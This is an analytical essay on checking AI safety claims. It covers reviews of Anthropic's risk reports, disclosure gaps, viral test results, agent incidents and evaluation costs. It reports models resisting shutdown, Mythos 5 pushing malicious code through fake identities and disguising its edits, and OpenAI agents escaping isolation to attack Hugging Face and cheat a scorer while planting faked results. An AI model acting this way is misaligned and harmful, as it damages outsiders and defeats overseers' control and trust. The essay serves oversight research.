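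Two more reviews followed the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report and called it "relatively lightweight". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized their review as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk was low. METR had much wider access for the R&D section, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

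The dates in METR's *Updates* show how long readers waited for each of these.

| Anthropic's report | Published | METR's review came | METR's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | 28 October 2025 | the same day | Low |
| Sabotage, Opus 4.6 | 10 February 2026 | 30 days later | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated R&D | 24 February 2026 | 73 days later | Very low, but the report didn't establish it |
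| Misalignment | 14 August 2026 | 67 days later | Low, with doubts about the method |
| Automated R&D | 14 August 2026 | 83 days later | Low, but a warning threshold may have been crossed |

METR has accepted Anthropic's overall rating in all five of its reviews. Anthropic may have been right each time, and METR's detailed objections make it unlikely that it approved the reports without scrutiny. But the reviews do not amount to five independent confirmations, because they all concern one company, overlap in the models and evidence they cover, and rely heavily on what that company chose to show METR.

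The disagreement over the warning threshold may matter more than the agreement over the level of risk. Developers use thresholds to decide in advance when to take extra precautions, and a threshold is little use if the company and its reviewer can't agree whether a model has passed it. The developer can also change the threshold, as Anthropic did for automated R&D and for new biological weapons between the two reports. Mowshowitz thought the new R&D wording was harder to follow but acceptable. He expected that if a leading company's model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it.

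### A fault that no reader could have found

In February Anthropic also said the risk that its models would help someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon was "very low but not negligible". The protections it listed included classifiers, programs that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. In August it disclosed that these classifiers had been off for part of its traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the gap covered platforms where paid contractors talk to the models and give feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

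The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off the blocking and also the logging that would have alerted reviewers to suspicious conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often with screening that could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic had in mind. When the company discovered the problem, it had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate red teaming. Anthropic also lowered the assessment it had given itself in February.

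Even a careful reader of the February report couldn't have discovered this. Anthropic described the classifiers in detail and apparently in good faith, and didn't itself know that the description was incomplete. Finding the gap would have required tracing the contractors' traffic through the company's systems and checking whether each safeguard was running. Once Anthropic knew where to look, it could use a model to review the stored transcripts. An outsider has neither the transcripts nor a reason to suspect that particular setting.

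Readers can still compare the claims in a detailed report with what they already know about the developer. Mowshowitz did this with Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would catch seriously misbehaving models. In 141,006 test runs, Anthropic's models had had unintended internet access, and in three incidents they had broken into real websites. The company didn't notice until it carried out a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. This is a good reason to want stronger evidence for the claim about monitoring, though it doesn't refute the claim, because the monitors at issue watch for a narrower kind of behaviour. Mowshowitz found other claims in the report hard to evaluate from outside, especially those about how Anthropic had trained the models.

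### How much developers disclose

Anthropic publishes far more of its reasoning than most developers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before, partly because the researchers added new questions and companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index measures only whether a company has disclosed something, so a report with a badly designed survey could score as well as one with a good survey.

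Documentation for agents is thinner. The AI Agent Index, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, covered 30 widely used agents. The developers of 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and 23 agents had no information on third-party testing. Only four had a system card written for the agent itself. Many agents run on another company's model, and the developer may point to that model's card instead. That card won't show what happens once someone connects the model to a browser, a company's files and a payment system.

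Developers sometimes publish safety documents after the decisions those documents should inform. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a model card. xAI launched Grok 4 that July and published a card six weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a card, saying that the model wasn't at the frontier. That judgement may have been sensible, but it was also a safety claim, and readers had no card to check it against. Shorter delays are common even among companies that disclose a lot. Anthropic published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February, at least four days after the system card.

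### What fuller reporting would save

In August 2025 Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, beginning with chemical and biological ones. Under STREAM, developers should explain which threat a test concerns and what result would cause alarm, give a sample question, and describe how they marked the answers. They should also state which version of the model took the test, what tools it had and how hard the testers tried to get its best performance. Each score should come with a measure of uncertainty and, where possible, a comparison with people and a description of who they were. Developers should then explain how the results led to their conclusion and what results would have changed it.

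Anthropic's survey was a different kind of test, but the same questions would have helped. The company already had the questionnaire, the possible answers and the count before and after follow-up. If it had printed them in an appendix, any reader could have seen within minutes that the lowest possible answer was "below 50%" and found the unanswered question in the count. Instead, METR had to get these details through a confidential process and then spend weeks turning what it learned into a public review. Other readers would have had to repeat that process, if Anthropic agreed.

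A reporting standard reduces the work of judging a developer's argument, but it doesn't ensure that the reported facts are true. A developer could follow STREAM fully and still misreport a score, or describe a safeguard that a forgotten setting had turned off. Finding these errors requires inspecting the developer's systems and records. But an inspector who doesn't have to spend the first month finding out what the test was can use that time for harder questions.

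### The case for saying less

Developers have legitimate reasons to leave things out. A full account of a safeguard's weak points would help anyone trying to get past it. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's security-focused reading of the report, notes that Anthropic omitted some weaknesses from the public version to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. Developers also withhold details that could help competitors. The passages Anthropic removed from its 2025 pilot report covered how it filters data and trains its models, and METR agreed that publishing them would plausibly have helped rivals and would have added little or nothing to safety.

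Anthropic handled those omissions in a way that left readers relatively little extra work. It marked each one where it occurred, and METR, which had both versions, confirmed that the marks were accurate. When METR pointed out that one redacted passage was important to the argument about how capable the models were, Anthropic added a summary of what it had shared. This arrangement works less well when most of the case is secret. METR could publish the main conclusions of its November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

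Detailed reports also attract criticism that silent companies escape. Mowshowitz was grateful for Anthropic's 186-page August report, noting that the company had revealed alarming things it didn't have to disclose. The headline on Constantin's article was about 133 million chats with the bioweapon filters off. A company with the same fault but no risk report would have avoided that headline, and a company that merely announced that its risks were low would not have mentioned a survey and so could not have miscounted it. Customers or legislators who rank developers by the number of known flaws will therefore tend to favour those that publish least. They would do better to ask first what each company has published that a critic could show to be wrong.

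## Demonstrations, charts and reports of danger that spread before they are checked

Few people will read a 186-page risk report, but one striking test result can reach a large audience within days. The result depends on conditions such as the model's exact instructions and tools, which people tend to leave out when they pass it on. A checker then has to find out whether the test happened as described and whether it supports what people now believe.

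### Models that resisted shutdown

In May 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some of OpenAI's models had sabotaged attempts to shut them down. Palisade gave each model a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. If the model still answered later problems, Palisade counted it as resisting.

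Others soon retold this as a story about survival instincts. By the end of the month Small Wars Journal (2025), which covers military affairs, had reported that OpenAI's o3 committed 79 successful acts of sabotage in 100 runs. The article called this "a dangerous capacity for self-preservation", mentioned *The Terminator* and warned of compromised military missions. But Palisade had measured whether a model got round a script, which doesn't show why it did so.

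The model had been told to finish the problems and also that it might be shut down, and the instructions may not have made clear which mattered more. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this explanation by reading the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in Palisade's set-up. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, they concluded that the model was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they told it that allowing shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting.

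Palisade had considered ambiguity too. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* tested increasingly firm instructions, the last of which said that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Firmer wording reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* then reported more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Behaviour varied greatly with the model and the wording. Some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time, even when explicitly instructed not to. Oddly, models were less likely to obey that instruction in the system prompt, where an operator puts standing orders, than in the user's message. Ambiguity probably explains much of the resistance, but it doesn't explain all of it.

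A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* argued that the motive didn't matter, because a model that blocks its shutdown only to finish some maths has still blocked it. The commenter added that more capable models will find many other unwanted actions that would help them finish a task. This seems right to me as a reading of the risk, but it gives up the claim that made the story famous, that the model was trying to preserve itself.

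Checking the demonstration cost little, because Palisade had published its prompts and anyone could use the models. DeepMind's researchers called their work a brief investigation. In BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a participant in a training project aimed to replicate the whole set-up in a week.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical review, accepts that the evidence suggests some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but questions whether this shows that future systems will resist when the result would be an existential catastrophe. It also notes that most of the results for twelve of Palisade's thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. In April, Fortune (2026) reported related behaviour in a University of California study, in which models acted to keep other models running. The researchers suggested that the models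 might be copying human loyalty from their training data, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents.

### The 80% ransomware figure

In April 2025 Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security made a much larger claim with much less evidence. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race: When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* examined about 2,800 attacks with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and attributed 80.83% of them to attackers who used AI.

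An attacker who uses AI hasn't necessarily used it in a given attack. A gang might only use a chatbot to translate its ransom notes. The subtitle had already blurred this distinction, and the trade press ignored it. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" more than 2,272 attacks and that the statistic came from "comprehensive, real-world data".

Security researchers who tracked ransomware gangs then criticized the paper. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that Kevin Beaumont dismissed the findings as almost complete nonsense and that Marcus Hutchins laughed at the methods. Critics objected that the paper counted a gang as using AI if it used AI for anything, and never explained how the authors knew. MIT took the paper down that autumn and promised a revised version, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading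 picture*.

This is the kind of case Temple has in mind, since the paper made a precise claim without showing the evidence for it. An expert pointed this out in very little time, but someone without that expertise would have had to investigate the gangs one by one. The paper stayed online for about half a year before the criticism forced its withdrawal. The withdrawal doesn't show that the true share is small. Criminals do use AI, but the paper gave no reliable estimate of how often.

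### A chart that lost its labels

METR's time-horizon chart began as a careful measurement. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. If that length is *h*, the model's horizon at any other success rate *p* is

*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β),

where β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is ten hours and β is 1. The model's horizon for 80% success is then 2.5 hours, and for 99% success it is about six minutes. A business that can tolerate few mistakes should care about the last figure, but the famous chart shows the first.

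Many people read the chart as showing how long an AI system can work on its own. In a clarification published by METR (2026), one of the chart's main authors explained that the horizon refers to the human labour in a task, so a model might finish a ten-hour task in minutes. The author still believed the core results, but thought many people overstated their precision and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support. Thompson (2026) made a more general point in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, writing that a metric that becomes a meme "gains in popularity what it loses in precision".

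People checking the chart have found faults in the measurement as well as in the retelling. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the error ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlapped substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. The chart also cut off the top of the range for Claude Opus 4.6, so readers couldn't see how uncertain its score was. *How to game the METR plot* found only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 fell. The topics were public, so a developer could raise its score by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. METR itself reported in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that its statistical model had mistakenly included an extra penalty term until March 2026.

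These critics could check METR's work without its invitation because it had published its methods and enough of its data. Their criticisms are mostly about where individual models fall on the plot. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* defended the overall trend, which covers six years and which researchers have also seen in other sets of tasks. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected to people who assumed that the doubling would continue indefinitely, as though a baby that doubled its weight would eventually weigh a trillion pounds. No such trend can last forever, but we can't infer from that when it will stop, and it has continued on METR's newer, longer tasks.

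### A vendor's warning about its own product

A company can gain from announcing that its product is dangerous, because customers can infer that the product is powerful. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. The company withheld the model from general release and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work under Project Glasswing.

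The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had the access to check part of this. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks and called the model "a step up over previous frontier models", but noted that such abilities were already improving quickly. This supports Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually good at hacking, but it doesn't confirm the thousands of flaws. Each program's maintainers have to judge those one at a time, and they already have a long queue of reports.

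AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, disputed how far ahead Mythos was. Its researchers showed small, openly available models code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, and the models recognised much of what Mythos had found. But AISLE had picked out the relevant code first, and recognising a flaw in a short passage is much easier than finding it in a large program. The test therefore shows that cheaper models could do part of the work, but not whether they could do all of it.

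Few others could run a direct comparison. Anthropic also limited the next model, Mythos 5, to invited users, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Restricting a dangerous model may well be prudent, but it leaves sceptics dependent on the company and the few testers it admits.

### An alarm that held up

AISI tested Mythos 5 in July. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, asking each to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It gave the models internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system.

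UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs in which agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

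AISI published this a week after discovering it and described its own part in what happened. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, its monitoring wasn't designed to catch this behaviour as it happened, and some misconfigured prompts made the task appear impossible. But in some runs Mythos 5 acted this way even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly. AISI said it didn't yet know how likely the behaviour was elsewhere, or how far the model believed it was in a fictional test.

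Some early coverage kept those caveats. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) mentioned the open internet access, the disabled filters and the doubt about what the model believed. Three days later, *Scientific American* ran *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) under the headline "AI agents went 'rogue' again", though the article was more careful than the headline. It quoted Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who thought talk of "going rogue" hid the human decisions involved: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, answered that agents from several developers had repeatedly chosen unauthorised routes, and that developers still couldn't prevent this despite enormous incentives to do so.

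The first figures also didn't show which models were at risk. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. Five of the other models never did, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. By the earlier formula, nine clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of 28%.

### Replaying the incident

AISI did not publish an explanation until 23 October, 80 days after its first report. The main question was whether Mythos 5 had attacked a real person because it honestly thought the person was part of the exercise. During the incident, it had called the people it targeted "personas".

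When the record of an agent's work grows too long, software routinely replaces it with a summary and the agent continues from there. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) produced a summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue. Another program simulated the responses to the model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet. In separate copies, the researchers asked the model directly whether an attack would hurt a real person and whether it was allowed.

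After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but even with 16 it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The model's justifications were often poor. For example, it inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" but acknowledge that they can't see what in the model's training produced it.

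So the innocent explanation, that the model would have stopped if told the target was real, was mostly wrong. Mitchell was partly right about human decisions, since different settings would have prevented the incident, but the settings don't explain why the model ignored evidence it could apparently understand.

The researchers then tested eight models on 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs.

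| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The low scores are hard to interpret. Anthropic's newer models raised the possibility that they were in a test of alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Their low scores may therefore reflect better behavior or a better ability to spot a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about this. GPT-6 Astra's high score may overstate the danger, because in 89% of its runs the model correctly stated that the results it was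 receiving were fabricated, and it might act differently against a real target.

An ordinary outsider could not have done this work, because it required the original transcripts, the models' full written reasoning and versions of the models without the usual filters. The researchers agreed terms with Anthropic for sharing the unredacted records, and Anthropic published a parallel analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. AISI also arranged to give METR the transcripts for an independent review.

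Checking whether anything similar had happened before was another large task. AISI had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts by the time iTnews reported on the incident. When Anthropic searched 141,000 transcripts in July, it missed one of the break-ins by its own models, and it found the missing records only while preparing material for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. Software scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. They found no further cases as serious as the first four. Anthropic could say this about its own records with some confidence, but it had needed several weeks, an enormous archive and a prompt from outside.

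### The attack on Hugging Face

The same month, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This report also proved accurate, and outside investigators added details that were stranger than the original account.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, examined the incident at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had discovered a way to leave one another messages. Around 700 joined the attack. They mainly aimed to learn how an automated scorer worked so they could cheat on their test. An estimated 30% to 40% of the test's tasks were impossible by the permitted method. The agents believed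 the scorer would read the record of their actions and detect the cheating. It wouldn't have, so they could have got full marks with a much simpler cheat they had already found.

The investigators spent six days on site, interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied. They took no fee. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and agreed on seven questions with them. The questions left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators said they had noted any redactions important to their conclusions.

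Even with this access, the evidence was hard to read. OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. Their model had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 transcripts also contained faked results that the attacking agents had planted as experiments.

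The investigators published on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack ended. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their analysis ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's report, released the same day, ran to 37. In a personal essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. The joint investigation supports calling it a major warning, but transcripts cannot confirm a forecast about whether there will be another.

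### Whether corrections reach the people who saw the claim

A correction can change minds if people see it. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain, and found that the fact-checks reduced false beliefs in all four countries. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. But the researchers made sure that participants saw the fact-checks.

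Outside experiments, corrections often don't reach the people who need them. Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler combined a survey with records of Americans' web browsing during the 2016 presidential campaign, and found that fact-checks of false stories almost never reached the people who had read those stories. Specialists often miss corrections too. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined about 13,000 passages in which biomedical papers cited work that a journal had already retracted, and found that only about 5% acknowledged the retraction.

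No one seems to have made a comparable measurement for claims about AI. The ransomware paper suggests the problem exists there too, because Sivesind's article was still online with the 80% figure in March 2026, months after MIT had withdrawn the source. But one uncorrected page doesn't show how many of its readers never learned of the withdrawal. Publishers could find out fairly easily by comparing how many people read an article with how many read its correction.

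### Early warnings and false alarms

Even if corrections spread poorly, waiting to be sure before publishing can delay a warning that others need. Had AISI waited for its October explanation of the incident, other testers who gave agents open internet access would have gone another 80 days without the warning. AISI could publish early because its August report described what the agents had done and left open why they had done it, so the later findings about motive didn't require a retraction.

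A warning can also be worth acting on when it is probably wrong. Suppose a precaution costs a company $10,000 and would prevent a $1 million loss if the warning is true. Taking the precaution saves money on average if the warning has more than a 1% chance of being true. Waiting for proof makes sense only if the precaution costs almost as much as the loss it would prevent.

That sum leaves out the effect of false alarms on later warnings. People who hear many false alarms may stop responding. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that, other things being equal, tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas where false alarms had been more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

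Americans get their official tornado warnings from one weather service, which takes the blame for its own mistakes. Warnings about AI come from companies, campaigners, academics and governments, and an audience that can't easily tell them apart may trust one group less because of another's errors. A security manager who bought new defences because of the 80% figure, and later learned that MIT had withdrawn it, has less reason to read the next report closely, even if it comes from AISI.

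## What it costs to run and repeat an evaluation

A security manager who no longer trusts published figures can pay someone to repeat the test behind them. This is easy for some tests, such as GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, reports that developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond match those of independent testers. Agents are much harder to test, because a single task can take hundreds of steps in a working computer environment, and an expert or another model may have to grade the result.

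The cost of an evaluation is roughly:

cost = tasks × repeats × configurations × price per run + fixed costs

A configuration is one model with one scaffold and one group of settings. The price per run covers use of the model, any other computing the task needs, grading, and the time someone spends reading transcripts. Fixed costs, such as building the tasks and paying people to attempt them for comparison, don't depend on the number of models tested.

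Suppose a checker runs each of 50 programming tasks eight times in each of three configurations, for a total of 1,200 runs. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) lists prices from $0.08 to $32 for a single run on one set of programming tasks, with a median of $3.26. At those prices, 1,200 runs could cost from $96 to $38,400, or about $3,900 at the median, before any fixed costs.

### The public price list

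Most public prices for testing agents, including Ndzomga's, come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent $40,000 testing 9 models on 9 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They generally ran each configuration once. Hugging Face calculates that running everything eight times would have cost about $320,000.

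Hugging Face also cites an "independent reproduction" that cost $46,000, but Ndzomga, who is also one of HAL's authors, got that figure by adding up the costs in HAL's own records, not by rerunning the evaluations. Those records by then covered 242 passes of an agent through a benchmark. The two totals agree because they cover largely the same spending.

HAL's software also often counted the same model call twice in those records, as Liu (2026) found in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*. Of 134 passes with logs, 70 showed exactly double the real usage and 46 were correct. One configuration listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. The true average price of a HAL run may therefore be well below $1.84. Liu found the error from public logs in a few days, without running an agent or calling a model, and HAL's maintainers confirmed it within five weeks. By 3 November they had added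 warnings to the leaderboard but hadn't recalculated the costs.

HAL's prices are also getting old, since they are mostly for 2025 models and HAL had paused new evaluations by the end of April 2026 to work on reliability. More recently, the investigators of the attack on Hugging Face needed their $400,000 of computing credits mostly to analyse existing transcripts.

### Where the money goes

Hugging Face estimates that one evaluation on PaperBench, a test in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500. Running OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, as the agent cost about $8,000, and using a smaller model to grade the work against 8,316 criteria cost another $1,320. Grading with o1 would have cost about $16,600, about twice as much as running the agent. A cheaper version of PaperBench costs about $4,200, but it grades the agent's code without running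 it, so it can't show whether the code reproduces the papers' results.

The table gives an example of each part of a bill. Where it says "assumed", the figures are only illustrations.

| Part of the bill | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model use | PaperBench, 20 papers | about $8,000 |
| Computing | MLE-Bench, 75 data-science contests at 24 hours each on one processor | about $2,700 |
| Building tasks | 100 tasks at an assumed 20 hours each and $100 an hour | $200,000 |
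| Human comparison | RE-Bench, 71 expert attempts at up to eight hours each and an assumed $100 an hour | up to $57,000 |
| Grading | PaperBench, with a smaller or larger model as the grader | $1,320 or $16,600 |
| Reading transcripts | 1,000 runs at an assumed 10 minutes each and $100 an hour | about $17,000 |
| Repeat runs | HAL, eight repeats instead of one | about $280,000 extra |

One AI attempt at all of RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning research skills, costs $140 to $840 in computing. Human participants can easily cost more than the AI, but a tester pays them once and can reuse their results for every later model.

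The scaffold can change the cost of using a model many times over. Hugging Face cites a comparison by Exgentic in which the most expensive configuration cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks. One reason is that many scaffolds send the model the whole record of its work again at every step. If each step adds *c* tokens to the record, an agent that takes *k* steps has to read

*c* × *k*(*k* + 1)/2 tokens.

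If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the model processes the full history every time, 10 steps use 110,000 tokens and 40 steps use 1.64 million. At $15 per million tokens, the price Hugging Face gives for Claude Opus 4.1, the cost rises from $1.65 to $24.60, so four times as many steps cost about 15 times as much. Developers' discounts for repeated text reduce the difference, as do scaffolds that summarise older steps.

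Paying more doesn't always produce a better score. On GAIA, a test of general assistance, one HAL configuration cost $2,828 and got 28.5% of the tasks right, while another cost $1,686 and got 57.6%. But too small a budget can understate what a model can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests by UK AISI in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget AISI tried.

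This favours a developer who claims that a model lacks some dangerous ability. The developer can support the claim with a basic scaffold and a small budget, but a checker may have to build a better scaffold and spend ten times as much on tokens to refute it. If the checker still doesn't find the ability, the result shows only that the ability didn't appear at that level of spending. OpenAI recommends that evaluators call such a result a lower bound.

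### What repeat runs buy

Many published scores come from one attempt at each task, which can make an agent look more dependable than it is. On τ-bench, a customer service test, Hugging Face reports that performance can fall from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when an agent has to succeed eight times in a row. If the agent had a 60% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would succeed all eight times on only 1.7% of tasks. The actual figure is higher because the agent solves some tasks nearly every time.

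METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a similar pattern. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. This affects how much a checker gains from repeating a test. With *T* tasks and *R* repeats, the standard error of the average score is

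√((*B* + *W*/*R*) / *T*),

where *B* measures how much the success rate differs between tasks and *W* measures how much results vary between attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, *B* is 1/6 and *W* is 1/12.

One attempt at each of 50 tasks then gives a standard error of 7.1 percentage points. Running each task eight times costs eight times as much but only reduces the error to 6.0 points. Trying 400 different tasks once each would take the same number of runs and reduce the error to 2.5 points, but someone would have to build 350 more tasks.

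Repeats are better value when a checker only wants to check a developer's reported score on those 50 tasks. The differences between tasks no longer matter, and eight repeats cut the error from 4.1 points to 1.4. So confirming the published score can cost much less than confirming what the developer says it means.

### Shorter tests

Testers can sometimes save money by leaving out most of the questions. In 2022 Stanford researchers spent roughly $100,000 on HELM, which tested 30 language models in 42 situations. Perlitz and colleagues later found that they could cut its computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Another group reduced MMLU, an exam with about 14,000 questions, to 100 questions and could still estimate models' scores with an error of about 2%. This is possible because many of the thousands of short questions in these tests measure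 much the same thing, and a fairly small number account for most of the differences between models.

Agent tests often have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, so there are fewer to cut, and each one that remains still requires a long run. An agent's results also depend on its scaffold, so tasks that distinguished between last year's agents may not distinguish between new ones.

Ndzomga suggests keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. This rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, and Hugging Face estimates the saving at 2 to 3.5 times. The information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion of agents that solve it, so it is greatest when half of them do. A task that only 2% of agents solve gives less than a tenth as much. On unfamiliar scaffolds, the best selection methods Ndzomga tried put about 90% of pairs of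 agents in the right order.

The shortened tests were worse at predicting the actual scores. They explained about 90% of the variation in the agents' full scores in the easiest comparison, but 54% in a harder one. A business choosing between two agents may only need to know which is better, but a safety claim usually concerns an absolute level, such as whether a model can carry out a certain kind of attack. One agent might score higher than the other while both are above that level or both below it.

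The filter also drops tasks that fewer than 30% of earlier agents could solve, which are the ones most likely to reveal a dangerous new ability. Ndzomga recommends rerunning the full test when capabilities change substantially, which is when a checker most needs the result.

*EarlyEval* (2026) tries to make each run cheaper by stopping an agent once its outcome looks predictable from the reference answers and records of other agents. This could work well for agents that fail in familiar ways, but it may cut off a new agent that can recover from mistakes that earlier agents did not.

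### Human comparisons that can't keep up

For its time-horizon chart, METR times professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity who have about five years' experience on average. For most tasks, it averages the times of their successful attempts.

These comparisons become more expensive as models improve, because the tasks get longer. If three people each spend half an hour on a task at $100 an hour, the comparison costs $150. At the same rate, a 27-hour task costs $8,100, and a hundred such tasks cost $810,000. These prices are illustrative, but the cost rises at least in proportion to the length of the task, and faster if more people give up on the long ones.

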